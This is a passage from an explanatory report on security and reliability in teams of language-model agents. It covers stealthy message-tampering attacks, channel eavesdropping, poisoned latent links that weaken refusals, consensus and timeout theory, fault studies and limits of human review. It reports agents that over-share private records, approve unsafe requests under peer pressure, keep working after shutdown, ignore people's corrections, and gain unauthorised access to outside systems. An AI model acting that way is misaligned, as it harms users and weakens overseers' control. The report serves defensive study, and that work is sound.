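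MAST's success rate ranged from 71.8 to 95.3 percent and its stealth score from 67.5 to 82.6 percent. The averages over all 18 combinations, in percent, show how MAST compares with earlier attacks.

| Attack | Success | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | 83 | 74 |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, particular output | 67 | 36 |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, refusal | 69 | 21 |
| Debate-Attack, in which an insider argues for a wrong answer | 39 | 55 |
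| AutoInject, an earlier attack on agent teams | 26 | 68 |

MAST did well on both attack success and stealth. AutoInject was almost as stealthy but rarely succeeded, while Agent-in-the-Middle usually succeeded but was easy to spot.

However, the comparison of success rates favours MAST in two ways. Yan and colleagues averaged Agent-in-the-Middle's success rate over its three levels of persuasiveness, whereas the original paper reported the highest. MAST also chooses its own goal for each task, so it can pick an easy one, while Agent-in-the-Middle must pursue a fixed goal.

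The stealth score of 74 percent may also overstate how well the attack avoids detection. If it is the chance that the inspector passes any one altered message, and the inspector judges each message independently, an attack that alters four messages would go completely unnoticed only about 30 percent of the time. The inspector was a 2024 model, and a newer one might do better. The attack also depends on a specially trained model. Without the training, it reached its goal only 32 to 36 percent of the time.

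Even so, MAST seems more worrying than Agent-in-the-Middle for teams of recent models, because it relies on plausible false information in a trusted agent's messages rather than on instructions.

### What an eavesdropper could learn

An attacker who can only read the messages may still learn a lot. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that gave its user an appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent. Someone checking only the confirmation would have seen no problem.

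AgentLeak measures how often this happens, using 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 sensitive items, such as diagnoses or account numbers, and the task requires three of them. Any other item that appears where it isn't needed counts as a leak. The multi-agent tests used a coordinator and one worker, with five models from 2024, and produced 4,979 usable runs.

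Dividing the work between the two agents reduced leaks in the final output, from 43.2 percent of runs with a single agent doing the same tasks to 27.2 percent. But it also created internal channels that leaked more often. The messages between the agents leaked in 68.8 percent of runs and their shared memory in 46.7 percent.

In 41.7 percent of all runs, an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean. These made up about 60 percent of the runs that leaked anywhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7 percent as the share of violations that an output-only audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak.

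AgentLeak also includes deliberate attacks. Those made through prompts, tools, memory and coordination between agents succeeded at similar rates, from 78.9 to 82.9 percent. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the similarity may be a ceiling effect, or may arise because most leaks are paraphrases, which are hard to prevent whatever the attack.

The simpler explanation, that the attacks made little difference, seems more likely. An attack counts as successful if any sensitive item leaks during the run, and the agents leaked about as often when nobody attacked them. Their messages leaked in 69.3 percent of runs without an attacker, 70.6 percent with a weak one and 66.3 percent with a strong one. The paper says that attacks raise leakage well above a baseline of 28 to 35 percent, but that baseline comes from a separate, smaller test. The attack success rates therefore can't show which type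 of attack is most dangerous, and probably reflect mostly ordinary over-sharing.

El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that over-sharing between two trusted agents is also not a breach. It becomes one if an outsider can read the channel, and the outsider wouldn't need to attack the agents to do that. How much the outsider would learn depends heavily on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's messages leaked in 28.1 percent of runs and Mistral Large's in 96.2 percent, so the overall average may be a poor guide to current models or larger teams.

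### Agents that exchange internal states

In some experimental multi-agent systems, agents send each other their internal states instead of text. These states are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes with and turns into words only at the end. Passing them directly, which is called latent communication, saves time and computation. If the sending and receiving models represent information differently, a small trained component called a link translates between them.

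Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the effect of changing the links but not the models. They scored each team's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Team | Text messages | Links trained on harmless maths | Links trained by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 | 78.3 |
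| Chain of three agents | 3.2 | 31.7 | 67.0 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 | 81.6 |

The middle column is perhaps the most surprising, because nobody attacked those teams. Training their links to help with maths made the teams more likely to carry out harmful requests. In the two-agent team, the probability that the receiving model began its answer with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text messages to 0.29 with a trained link. Forcing the answer to begin with "Sorry" reduced the compliance score from 31.1 to 1.6, so the model could evidently still refuse, but the link made it less likely to begin a refusal.

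An attacker may not need to control every link, and which link they control can matter more than how many. In the chain, altering only the link into the final agent gave a score of 70.0, altering only the earlier link gave 62.2, and altering both gave 67.0. The gap between 70.0 and 67.0 is small, so it's safer to conclude that altering the earlier link as well added nothing than that it weakened the attack. In the team with two experts, altering either link alone scored within about three points of altering both.

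These attacks require access to the links' training, or at least to the training data. When harmful examples made up a tenth of the data, the average score rose from 27.9 to 58.2. Retraining the compromised links for safety reduced the average score across all attacks and teams from 70.3 to 4.8. The models had only one to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* examines attacks that alter agents' internal states while a team is running. On maths problems, a team normally got 87 percent right. Under one version of the attack, its accuracy averaged 81 percent when the attacker altered an agent's own internal states and 47 percent when the attacker altered the states passed between agents. Text-based teams, by contrast, lost more accuracy when the attacker changed an agent's role instructions than when the attacker changed a message.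 The paper's explanation is that a receiving agent can reinterpret or correct a written message, whereas internal states enter its computation directly.

This pattern doesn't always hold. With the strongest version of the attack on programming problems, average accuracy fell to 17 percent through attacks on the agents and 19 percent through attacks on the handoffs. The attacker also needs privileged access, for example to the servers that run the models or to software that stores their internal states. People can't read these states like ordinary messages, but an automated monitor detected many of the altered handoffs.

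### Can an outsider reach the messages?

All the tampering experiments give the attacker access to a channel, which an attacker would not have in many real teams. Yan and colleagues point out that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mainly run in an ordinary code environment, where agents communicate through function calls or between processes on the same system. An outsider can't intercept a function call without first breaking into the computer. After breaking in, they could usually rewrite the agents' instructions too, so they would gain little from tampering with messages. If the accounting firm runs its whole invoice team as one program on its own computer, with its own models, channel attacks should be a minor concern.

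Teams whose agents run on different servers send messages over a network, but they can encrypt them with TLS, the standard protection for web traffic. Lun and colleagues accept that TLS stops an eavesdropper on the network from changing messages, but they are concerned about intermediaries. TLS protects a message only as far as the other end of the connection. If that is a gateway or message broker run by another company, the service decrypts the message before passing it on. A dishonest employee or an intruder at that company could then read or change the text, even though every connection is encrypted.

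Hosted models can create the same exposure for a team that runs inside one program. Each time an agent plans a step, the program sends the model a prompt that includes the messages the agent has received. If the prompt goes through an intermediary, so do the messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues, for instance, reached all five of their models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different providers. Such a service can see nearly everything the agents tell each other and could in principle alter the replies.

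Shared storage is another exception, because an attacker needs only permission to write to the common file or memory. Many more people may have access to a shared folder than to the program that runs the agents.

Agents are probably most exposed to these attacks when they belong to different organisations. Their messages are more likely to pass through outside services, no single organisation controls the whole path, and each agent has to judge whether an unfamiliar sender is genuine. Teams that span organisations are still uncommon, so for now channel attacks seem less urgent for most organisations than prompt injection, which needs only a document that an agent will read.

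## What happens when messages are lost or an agent falls silent?

Suppose the orchestrator in the invoice team asked the reviewer to test the coder's program half an hour ago and still has not received a verdict. The reviewer may have crashed, or it may still be working through a large batch of invoices. The verdict may have been lost in transit, or the request may never have reached the reviewer. An attacker or an ordinary fault could have caused any of these.

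The right response to a silent reviewer depends on the cause. If the reviewer has crashed, the orchestrator should start a new one, but if the reviewer is only slow, it should wait. If the channel is down, a new reviewer on the same channel would be silent too. The orchestrator can't tell these cases apart, because it receives no messages in any of them. Asking the reviewer whether it is still there doesn't help much, since a missing reply would have the same possible causes.

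### Why no protocol can guarantee a decision

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that this ambiguity can prevent a group from ever reaching a decision. Each participant in their model starts with a 0 or a 1, and the group has to settle on one of the two. The system is fully *asynchronous*, meaning that messages and computations can take any length of time and the participants have no synchronised clocks. If even one participant may crash, no deterministic protocol for such a system can guarantee that the group will ever decide.

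The other assumptions make agreement easier. No agent lies, and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though perhaps late and out of order. The proof has two steps and uses the idea of an *undecided* group, which could still end up with either value depending on what happens next.

1. At least one starting position is undecided. Take a start that always leads to 0 and a start that always leads to 1, and turn the first into the second by changing one participant's value at a time. If no start were undecided, then at some point a change to one participant's value would switch the outcome. But that participant might crash before sending anything. The others would then behave identically whichever value it had, so its value can't have fixed the outcome.
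2. An undecided group can stay undecided forever. If one participant's next step always settled the outcome, the others couldn't decide without it, but they have to be able to in case it has crashed. Fischer and colleagues use this to show that the network can always deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, in a way that leaves the group undecided.

This produces an endless run in which no participant crashes. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause it, because the participants must be ready to continue without any one of them.

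The theorem shows that an unlucky order of events can postpone a decision forever, but not that this is likely. Fischer and colleagues say that consensus may be achievable in practice, either with realistic assumptions about timing or by requiring a decision only with probability 1. They also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of participants are running at the start and none crashes afterwards. An agent that never starts is therefore easier to handle than one that stops partway through.

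The theorem doesn't strictly apply to most teams of language-model agents, because they have clocks and their output is usually partly random. But random wording doesn't guarantee that a group will converge, and a designer who wants a guarantee still has to assume something about timing. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for agent systems, promises an eventual decision only under a timing assumption. The design has no failure detector or adaptive timeout, and the paper leaves open how to prove that its agents would reach a decision.

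### Timeouts and what they cost

The usual solution is a timeout, which treats a long enough silence as a crash. Suppose a healthy reviewer finishes within five minutes in 95 percent of cases and within an hour in the rest. With a five-minute timeout, the orchestrator gives up on a healthy reviewer one time in 20. With a one-hour timeout, it never makes that mistake, but it waits the full hour whenever a reviewer really has crashed.

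Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, showed that a group can tolerate a lot of these mistakes. In their design, every participant has a failure detector, a component that lists the other participants it suspects of having crashed. The lists may be wrong infinitely often and may differ between participants. The group can still reach consensus if a majority of participants never crash and the lists have two properties:

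- *Completeness*: every participant that crashes eventually stays permanently on some working participant's list.
- *Accuracy*: from some point on, at least one working participant is on no working participant's list.

One way to build such a detector is to have every participant send regular "is-alive" messages. If these stop arriving from one participant, the others add it to their lists. If another message later arrives from that participant, they remove it and give it a longer timeout in future. In a fully asynchronous system this can still fail, because delays may keep growing faster than the timeouts. In many real systems, though, the timeouts eventually become long enough for the group to finish.

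If the failure detector keeps making mistakes, the group may never decide, but Chandra and Toueg's protocols ensure that the members never decide on different values. The protocols also let a wrongly suspected participant carry on as normal, whereas an older system called Isis forced it to crash.

Timeouts cause some extra problems for language-model agents. An "is-alive" message shows that a program is running but not that the agent is making progress, so an agent that repeats the same useless step would pass the check. An agent wrongly suspected of having failed may also finish its work after a replacement has started. This duplication does little harm if both agents are only judging the same program, but it would be a problem if both paid the same invoice.

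When the same agent retries a task, its failed attempt usually stays in the text it reads, which makes errors more likely on the next attempt, according to *Why Retrying Fails* (2026). The paper also cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog, in which 5 percent of calls to language models returned errors. At that rate, if errors were independent, a task with 20 calls would hit at least one error about 64 percent of the time, so agents have to deal with missing replies even when nobody is attacking them.

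### When other agents are waiting

Silence spreads most simply when other agents wait for the silent one. In the invoice team, the orchestrator can't report to the employee until it has the reviewer's verdict, so a silent reviewer stops the release. Groups that discuss a question in rounds have the same weakness. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that standard workflows wait for every agent to finish a round before checking for agreement, so each round takes as long as its slowest agent.

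Agents can also block each other even when none has crashed. Suppose the coder has locked the program file and is waiting for the sample invoices, while the reviewer has locked the invoices and is waiting for the program, so neither can continue. Engineers call this circular waiting a *deadlock*. *DPBench* (2026), a benchmark of deadlock among language-model agents, describes two classical ways to prevent it. Either all agents pick up shared resources in the same fixed order, or one agent picks them up in the reverse order of the others.

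*SyncPlan* (2026) instead detects deadlocks while the team is running. It draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for, and has a coordinator make a new plan whenever the arrows form a loop. However, this wouldn't detect an agent waiting for a crashed peer, because the crashed agent isn't waiting for anyone, so the arrows don't form a loop. A team would need a timeout for that case as well.

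### When the group needs a quorum

Groups that vote can often decide without some of their members, but only up to a point. Suppose that 12 agents are choosing a plan and will stop when two thirds of all agents, or eight, vote to stop. A silent agent then has the same effect as a vote against stopping. If four agents are silent, the other eight can still decide if they are unanimous. If a fifth falls silent, the group can't decide even if the remaining seven agree.

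*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) used this two-thirds rule in simulations where agents had to agree on a number. Only 41.6 percent of 600 runs without attackers reached a valid consensus, and most of the others ran out of time. The models were small (8 and 14 billion parameters), so stronger ones may do better, but a group can evidently miss its quorum even when every member is responding.

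A group can avoid getting stuck by counting only the agents that are present. It then needs two thirds of those still responding.

| Silent agents | Votes needed if all 12 count | Votes needed if only present agents count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 4 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 5 | 8, but only 7 are left | 5 of 7 |
| 8 | 8, but only 4 are left | 3 of 4 |

The group gains liveness but may lose consensus. Suppose no agent has crashed, but a network fault has split the group into seven agents and five. Each side concludes that the other has gone and counts only its own members. The larger side then needs five votes and the smaller side four, so they may decide on different plans. This can't happen when all 12 agents count, because a plan then needs eight votes. Any two sets of eight agents share at least four members, who would have to vote for both plans.

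Counting only present agents also gives more power to anyone who can silence the others. In a group of 12, three compromised agents are well short of the eight votes they need. If eight of the nine honest agents fell silent, those three could decide for everyone.

A fixed minimum number of votes is a reasonable compromise. If every decision needs at least seven of the original 12 votes, two separate groups can't both decide, because they would need 14 agents between them. If only seven agents remain, they can still choose a plan, but only unanimously. This assumes that agents vote honestly. The threshold has to be higher if some agents may tell different peers different things.

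### When the work moves to other agents

Silence can also spread through overload. Suppose that three coders each handle 10 tasks an hour and can manage up to 12. If one crashes and the other two share its work, each of them gets 15 tasks and may fail as well. More generally, if $n$ agents share the work equally and each has spare capacity equal to a fraction $\alpha$ of its normal load, the survivors of a single crash can cope only if

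$$\alpha \geq \frac{1}{n-1}.$$

Three coders therefore need 50 percent spare capacity, while 11 coders need only 10 percent.

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, studied this process in large networks where the load is uneven. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path, and a node's load $L_j$ is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Its capacity is

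$$C_j = (1+\alpha)L_j.$$

When one node fails, its traffic moves to other paths. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

Most of Motter and Lai's networks had about 5,000 nodes, with a few hubs and many nodes that had only one or two links. With 20 percent spare capacity, removing the node with the highest load shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Removing a random node usually did little damage, because most nodes carried little traffic. In a network where every node had three links, no cascade occurred even with only 5 percent spare capacity. Motter and Lai found the same vulnerability in a map of the western United States power grid. Losing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every node could carry twice its normal load.

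These results don't transfer directly to today's agent teams, which are much smaller. Nodes in the model also fail permanently, whereas an overloaded agent may only slow down. In a star such as the invoice team, losing the hub disconnects all the other agents at once, without a cascade.

The closest parallel for language-model agents may be a failure at a company that hosts their models. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tested switching between such providers. When the main provider failed, 100 simultaneous requests moved to a backup that accepted 15 a minute. The backup rejected most of them, and the rejected requests all came back exactly two seconds later. At that rate, 85 waiting requests would produce about 2,500 attempts a minute, so the backup's limit never had time to reset, and the failure spread to the whole system. Adding a random delay to each retry let the limit reset. Agents that don't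 message each other directly may still depend on the same provider, so a graph of who messages whom would not show this risk.

### What happens when someone damages the messages on purpose

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conducted what they believe is the first experimental study devoted to communication faults in language-model teams, with more than 29,000 runs. No attacker was involved. The researchers introduced one kind of fault at a time and compared each faulty run with a fault-free run of the same task.

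One taxonomy of communication faults, based on 31 standards and earlier studies, has 29 categories. Twenty describe where a fault starts, such as a damaged cable or an expired deadline. Seven describe what the receiving agent sees: a message that is late, missing, duplicated, out of order or out of date, changed in meaning, incomplete or unreadable, or in the wrong format. The last two describe the effects on the team, which are a breakdown in its operation, such as a failed delegation, and corruption of its plans and evidence.

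In 3,600 test runs with network faults, the symptom often didn't match the cause, so an agent that sees a timeout learns very little about what went wrong. A fixed delay produced a late message 58.3 percent of the time and a timeout 41.7 percent of the time. Lost data, broken connections and temporary splits in the network also caused timeouts. In 36 percent of the runs, the receiving agent showed none of the symptoms the researchers tracked.

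The main experiment used 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, an internet forum, software repair and office work. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash or one of two smaller Qwen models and worked in one of three arrangements:

- a chain from planner to worker to verifier to a final decision-maker;
- the same chain with a bypass that carried the worker's evidence straight to the decision-maker (the paper's name for this is "Flat");
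- a supervisor with one worker.

Of 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 reached their target, and the team failed the task in 80.2 percent of these runs. This rate is a poor estimate of how often everyday network faults ruin a task, because Zhou and colleagues placed the faults at important handoffs. It also includes tasks that the team would have failed anyway, so a comparison with fault-free runs is more informative. Among tasks that the team completed without faults, the faults caused failure about 97 percent of the time in the chain and the supervised team, and 37 to 62 percent of the time with the bypass, depending on the model.

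#### Failures without a warning

Some failures were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, roughly two thirds of the total, and 1,722 of these (20.7 percent) were silent. The share depended heavily on the type of fault.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
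| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Outdated evidence delivered | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost completely | 0% |
| Evidence missed its deadline | 0% |

Losing a whole message was easier to notice than losing part of one. The run visibly stalled when the evidence never arrived, because the next agent had nothing to work with, but a partial message was still readable and the next agent usually carried on. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, likewise reports that faulty runs often finish without an error message.

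The figure for missing evidence depends partly on how Zhou and colleagues defined success, because some tasks required the final answer to have the right supporting evidence. In one forum task, the team of agents gave the correct answer, but the run counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted a message with three required fields missing.

#### Which faults did the most harm

The types of fault were similarly harmful overall, with average failure rates from 73.4 percent for timeouts to 85.5 percent for missing parts. Failure rates varied much more between tasks. These are the failure rates for the chain with a bypass.

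| Task | Evidence altered | Part of the evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Internet forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Software repair | 3.1% | 100.0% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100.0% |

Website administration was less sensitive to both faults. Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each task uses evidence. The forum, software and office tasks needed explicit evidence for the final decision, so the team usually failed if part of it was missing. In a shopping task, the agent might already have completed the purchase correctly before a damaged message caused the team to reject it.

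The harm also depended on when a message got lost, most clearly in the website administration tasks. With DeepSeek, the teams completed the following percentages of the tasks that they could do when there was no fault.

| Arrangement | Request lost | Tool result lost | Final evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90.7 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Supervisor and worker | 94.6 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Chain with bypass | 87.0 | 75.9 | 94.4 |

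Agents doing these tasks consult their tools repeatedly, so they can often replace a lost result. Of 110 runs of the chain and the supervised team that lost a tool result, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. The agents had finished using their tools by the final handoff, so only the bypass could still deliver the evidence. In the forum, software and office tasks, the agents never fetched lost information a second time, and every run that lost a request or a tool result failed.

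Changing the arrangement helped much more than changing the model. Adding the bypass rescued 19.3 to 27.0 percent of failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2 to 4.5 percent. But the bypass carried an intact copy of the evidence, so it was almost certain to help when the fault hit the final handoff. It made almost no difference when the fault came earlier. It also hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6 percent of runs with the chain and 16.6 percent with the bypass.

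Zhou and colleagues also tried two kinds of protection on a smaller set of tasks. One resends lost messages and ignores duplicates, while the other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent and fetches it again if not. Of 106 failures, the first rescued 72 and the second the other 34, with no overlap. Neither could help when the fault affected every path by which good evidence might arrive.

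### How often do teams fail with nobody interfering?

Multi-agent systems also fail often when all their messages arrive. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 records of teams at work in seven frameworks, including AutoGen, and found failure rates of 41 to 86.7 percent. They sorted the causes into 14 failure modes in three groups. (Their taxonomy is called MAST, but it has nothing to do with the message attack of the same name.)

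- *System design*: for example, the task description is ambiguous or an agent's role is unclear.
- *Misalignment between agents*: for example, communication breaks down or agents work from different versions of the facts.
- *Task verification*: for example, nobody checks the output properly.

Several of these failures look like the results of an attack. A reviewer that passes a faulty program may be compromised, or it may just have checked the program poorly. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old, so current teams probably fail less often. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that a developer can't use the taxonomy to predict which of the 14 failure modes a particular design is likely to have.

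Later work suggests that ordinary failures are still hard to trace to a single cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines failures that arise while agents discuss a problem over several rounds, and it allows more than one label for each failed run because several causes often interact.

A high baseline failure rate makes attacks harder to measure and to notice. Without a matching set of undisturbed runs, researchers may blame the attacker for failures that would have happened anyway. And if a company's agents already fail at four tasks in ten, staff have little reason to suspect an attacker when one more verdict goes missing.

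## What changes when people are among the participants?

The employee in the invoice team is a node with two one-way channels, one carrying instructions to the agents and the other carrying reports back. The employee's instructions define what counts as a correct result, and the employee's approval is often the last check before it takes effect.

### Does the instruction come from the person in charge?

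Suppose that halfway through the job the orchestrator receives a message saying that monthly average exchange rates are now acceptable. The message may come from the employee, a colleague with no authority over the job, or an attacker who has forged the sender, which can also happen between agents. The change of plan isn't suspicious in itself, because people often change their minds. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a system that carries out tasks in a web browser. Several revised their goals after seeing partial or complete results.

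A login can establish who sent a message, but the agents also need to know whether that person may give the order. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which an organisation can lose track of who authorised an agent's action:

- The agent acts through an account that several people share.
- The agent serves several people, and nobody records which of them requested each task.
- The organisation's identity system doesn't link the agent to an accountable person.

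They consider all three fixable with existing technology. Language models add a harder problem, because developers mostly train them to deal with one user at a time and rarely train them to question that user's authority. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which agents summarising meetings with several participants leaked private information about 40 percent of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. Those tests measured confidentiality, but an agent that confuses who may see information could well make the same mistake about who may give it orders.

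Delegation makes authority even harder to check. The coder never hears from the employee directly, and the attack on the CaMeL team succeeded because its messaging agent was in the same position.

Agents may also treat their peers' support as a substitute for permission. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) varied how many teammates backed an unsafe request in a software task. Claude Opus 5.5 approved the request in 18 of 81 runs with one supporter and in 35 to 39 of 81 with four or more. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved it, in 36 runs each at every team size, so the weakness depends on the model.

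If the employee cancels the job and the orchestrator shuts down, a coder it started may keep working unless the shutdown also reaches the coder. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that a shutdown pass down to every sub-agent, and that withdrawing a permission partway through a task interrupt the agents using it.

Even a genuine instruction from a person that arrives intact may have no effect. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from mid-2025 in AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers share a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The people were right and had the authority to say so, but the agents gave more weight to the file and their own stored notes.

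### Why a mistake can look checked

The employee rarely sees the agents' work directly. If the researcher reports the wrong exchange rate, the coder builds it into the program, and the reviewer confirms that the program converts the sample invoices at that rate. The orchestrator then tells the employee that the program has passed review. Every statement in the summary may be true, but the employee could reasonably assume that several agents had checked the rate, when none has checked it since the researcher reported it.

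Summaries can also introduce mistakes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes through three systems that write research reports. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8 percent of the extracts from single documents contained mistakes, compared with 62 percent of the summaries that combined several documents. Some of these mistakes are missing citations, so the figures overstate how often the text is false. Still, a person who reads only the combined summary gets the less reliable version.

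In one session in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, a participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The system's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could have found the mistake by looking at the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

### How often do people notice a wrong report?

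There is little direct evidence on how often people notice a wrong report from a team of agents. The most informative experiments test people who are checking what looks to them like a single agent.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the system had estimated the child's price because it couldn't find the real one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

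In the second study, participants judged answers that Magentic-UI had already produced. They saw the full record of the system's work along with one of three displays: a flowchart of the steps, a written explanation with citations, or a checklist of requirements and assumptions.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Explanation with citations | 52% | 83% |
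| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. However, each display came with different questions, which may account for some of the difference. In the third study, an improved display helped participants find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the answer than users of the old display.

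A larger experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the employee's position. In it, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's program passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39 percent). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have missed most of the bad approvals.

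Skill made some difference. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents didn't help. Participants fixed 28 percent of the defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had done.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when one correct task had come between the failure and the defect. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a team that usually works well may get its least careful review when it makes a rare mistake.

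*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a real team of one person and several agents that worked on three X-ray experiments. The person caught errors made by others in 18, 8 and 18 percent of all corrections, and the lead agent did so in 18, 25 and 22 percent. The person often spotted results that made no scientific sense, particularly in plots, whereas the agents often found problems in code and logs. The percentages cover only errors that somebody caught, so they don't show how many everyone missed. The person also introduced errors, mostly slips, misread statuses and poor estimates.

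Adding more agents could make a person's job easier or harder. A good reviewer agent would remove some errors before the person saw them, but its approval might also make the remaining errors more convincing. None of these experiments compares the same people checking the same work with and without a reviewer agent.

### A slow, absent or overloaded person

An employee at lunch looks the same to the orchestrator as a crashed agent. If the team needs the employee's approval, it waits, and if the team votes, the absence counts as a missing vote. A timeout helps less with a person than with an agent, because the team can't launch a replacement for the employee, and a colleague may not have the authority to give that approval.

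The team also needs a rule for what to do when an employee doesn't reply. Treating silence as refusal lets a busy employee hold up all the work, while treating it as approval removes the human check whenever the employee is too busy to look. One compromise is to let reversible work continue and wait only before irreversible steps, which is when Magentic-UI asks for approval. The invoice team could then draft the program and test it overnight, but not release it without approval.

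Too many requests can have the same effect as an absence. Suppose one employee supervises ten invoice teams, each team asks for six approvals an hour, and a careful review takes three minutes. The teams produce 60 requests an hour and the employee can review 20, so after an eight-hour day 320 requests are waiting. If $n$ teams each make $r$ requests an hour and a review takes $t$ hours, one person can keep up only if

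$$nrt \leq 1.$$

Here $nrt$ is 3, so the company must employ three full-time reviewers, reduce the number of requests or cut each review to one minute. Shorter reviews are the easiest to arrange but probably the most dangerous. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show how much it would help to check for longer.

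Reid and colleagues call this problem oversight saturation. They warn that reviewers come to trust automated output too much, approve repeated requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. An organisation may not notice, because the approvals keep arriving. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when requests exceed it. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests and counting how many reviewers catch. This seems especially useful given how poorly confidence tracked accuracy in the coding experiment. However, their report focuses mainly on interactions between agents and doesn't test these measures.

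At the largest scale, there are too many records for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one per minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them.

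When agents read the transcripts for a person, they add another summary between that person and the evidence. An earlier search by Anthropic, which also relied on agents, missed a set of transcripts containing one of the four incidents. Staff came across the set later while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator.

### Interrupted communication with robots

Research on human-robot teams gives some idea of how people respond to unreliable communication. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) had each participant scan QR codes with the help of two robots, under either full or interrupted communication. The published statistics imply 23 participants. Participants sent the robots an average of 35 messages when communication was interrupted, compared with 12 under full communication. They also completed more scans alone (6.4 against 5.3), while the number of scans they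 shared with the robots did not change significantly.

*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that participants took 8 minutes 28 seconds with interruptions and 6 minutes 15 seconds without. People seem to have kept going by repeating themselves and doing more of the work on their own. This is possible when the task is scanning a code, but a person supervising software agents often can't do the missing work in a reasonable time. The extra messages could also worsen congestion on an already busy channel.

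The experiment interrupted messages without falsifying them, so it does not show how people respond to a robot's plausible but false report. The evidence on drones is weaker. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that small delays or distortions can break up a drone team, including one with human-operated aircraft, if they come when the team is replanning or handing over tasks. This is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment.

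### The false tip in Philadelphia

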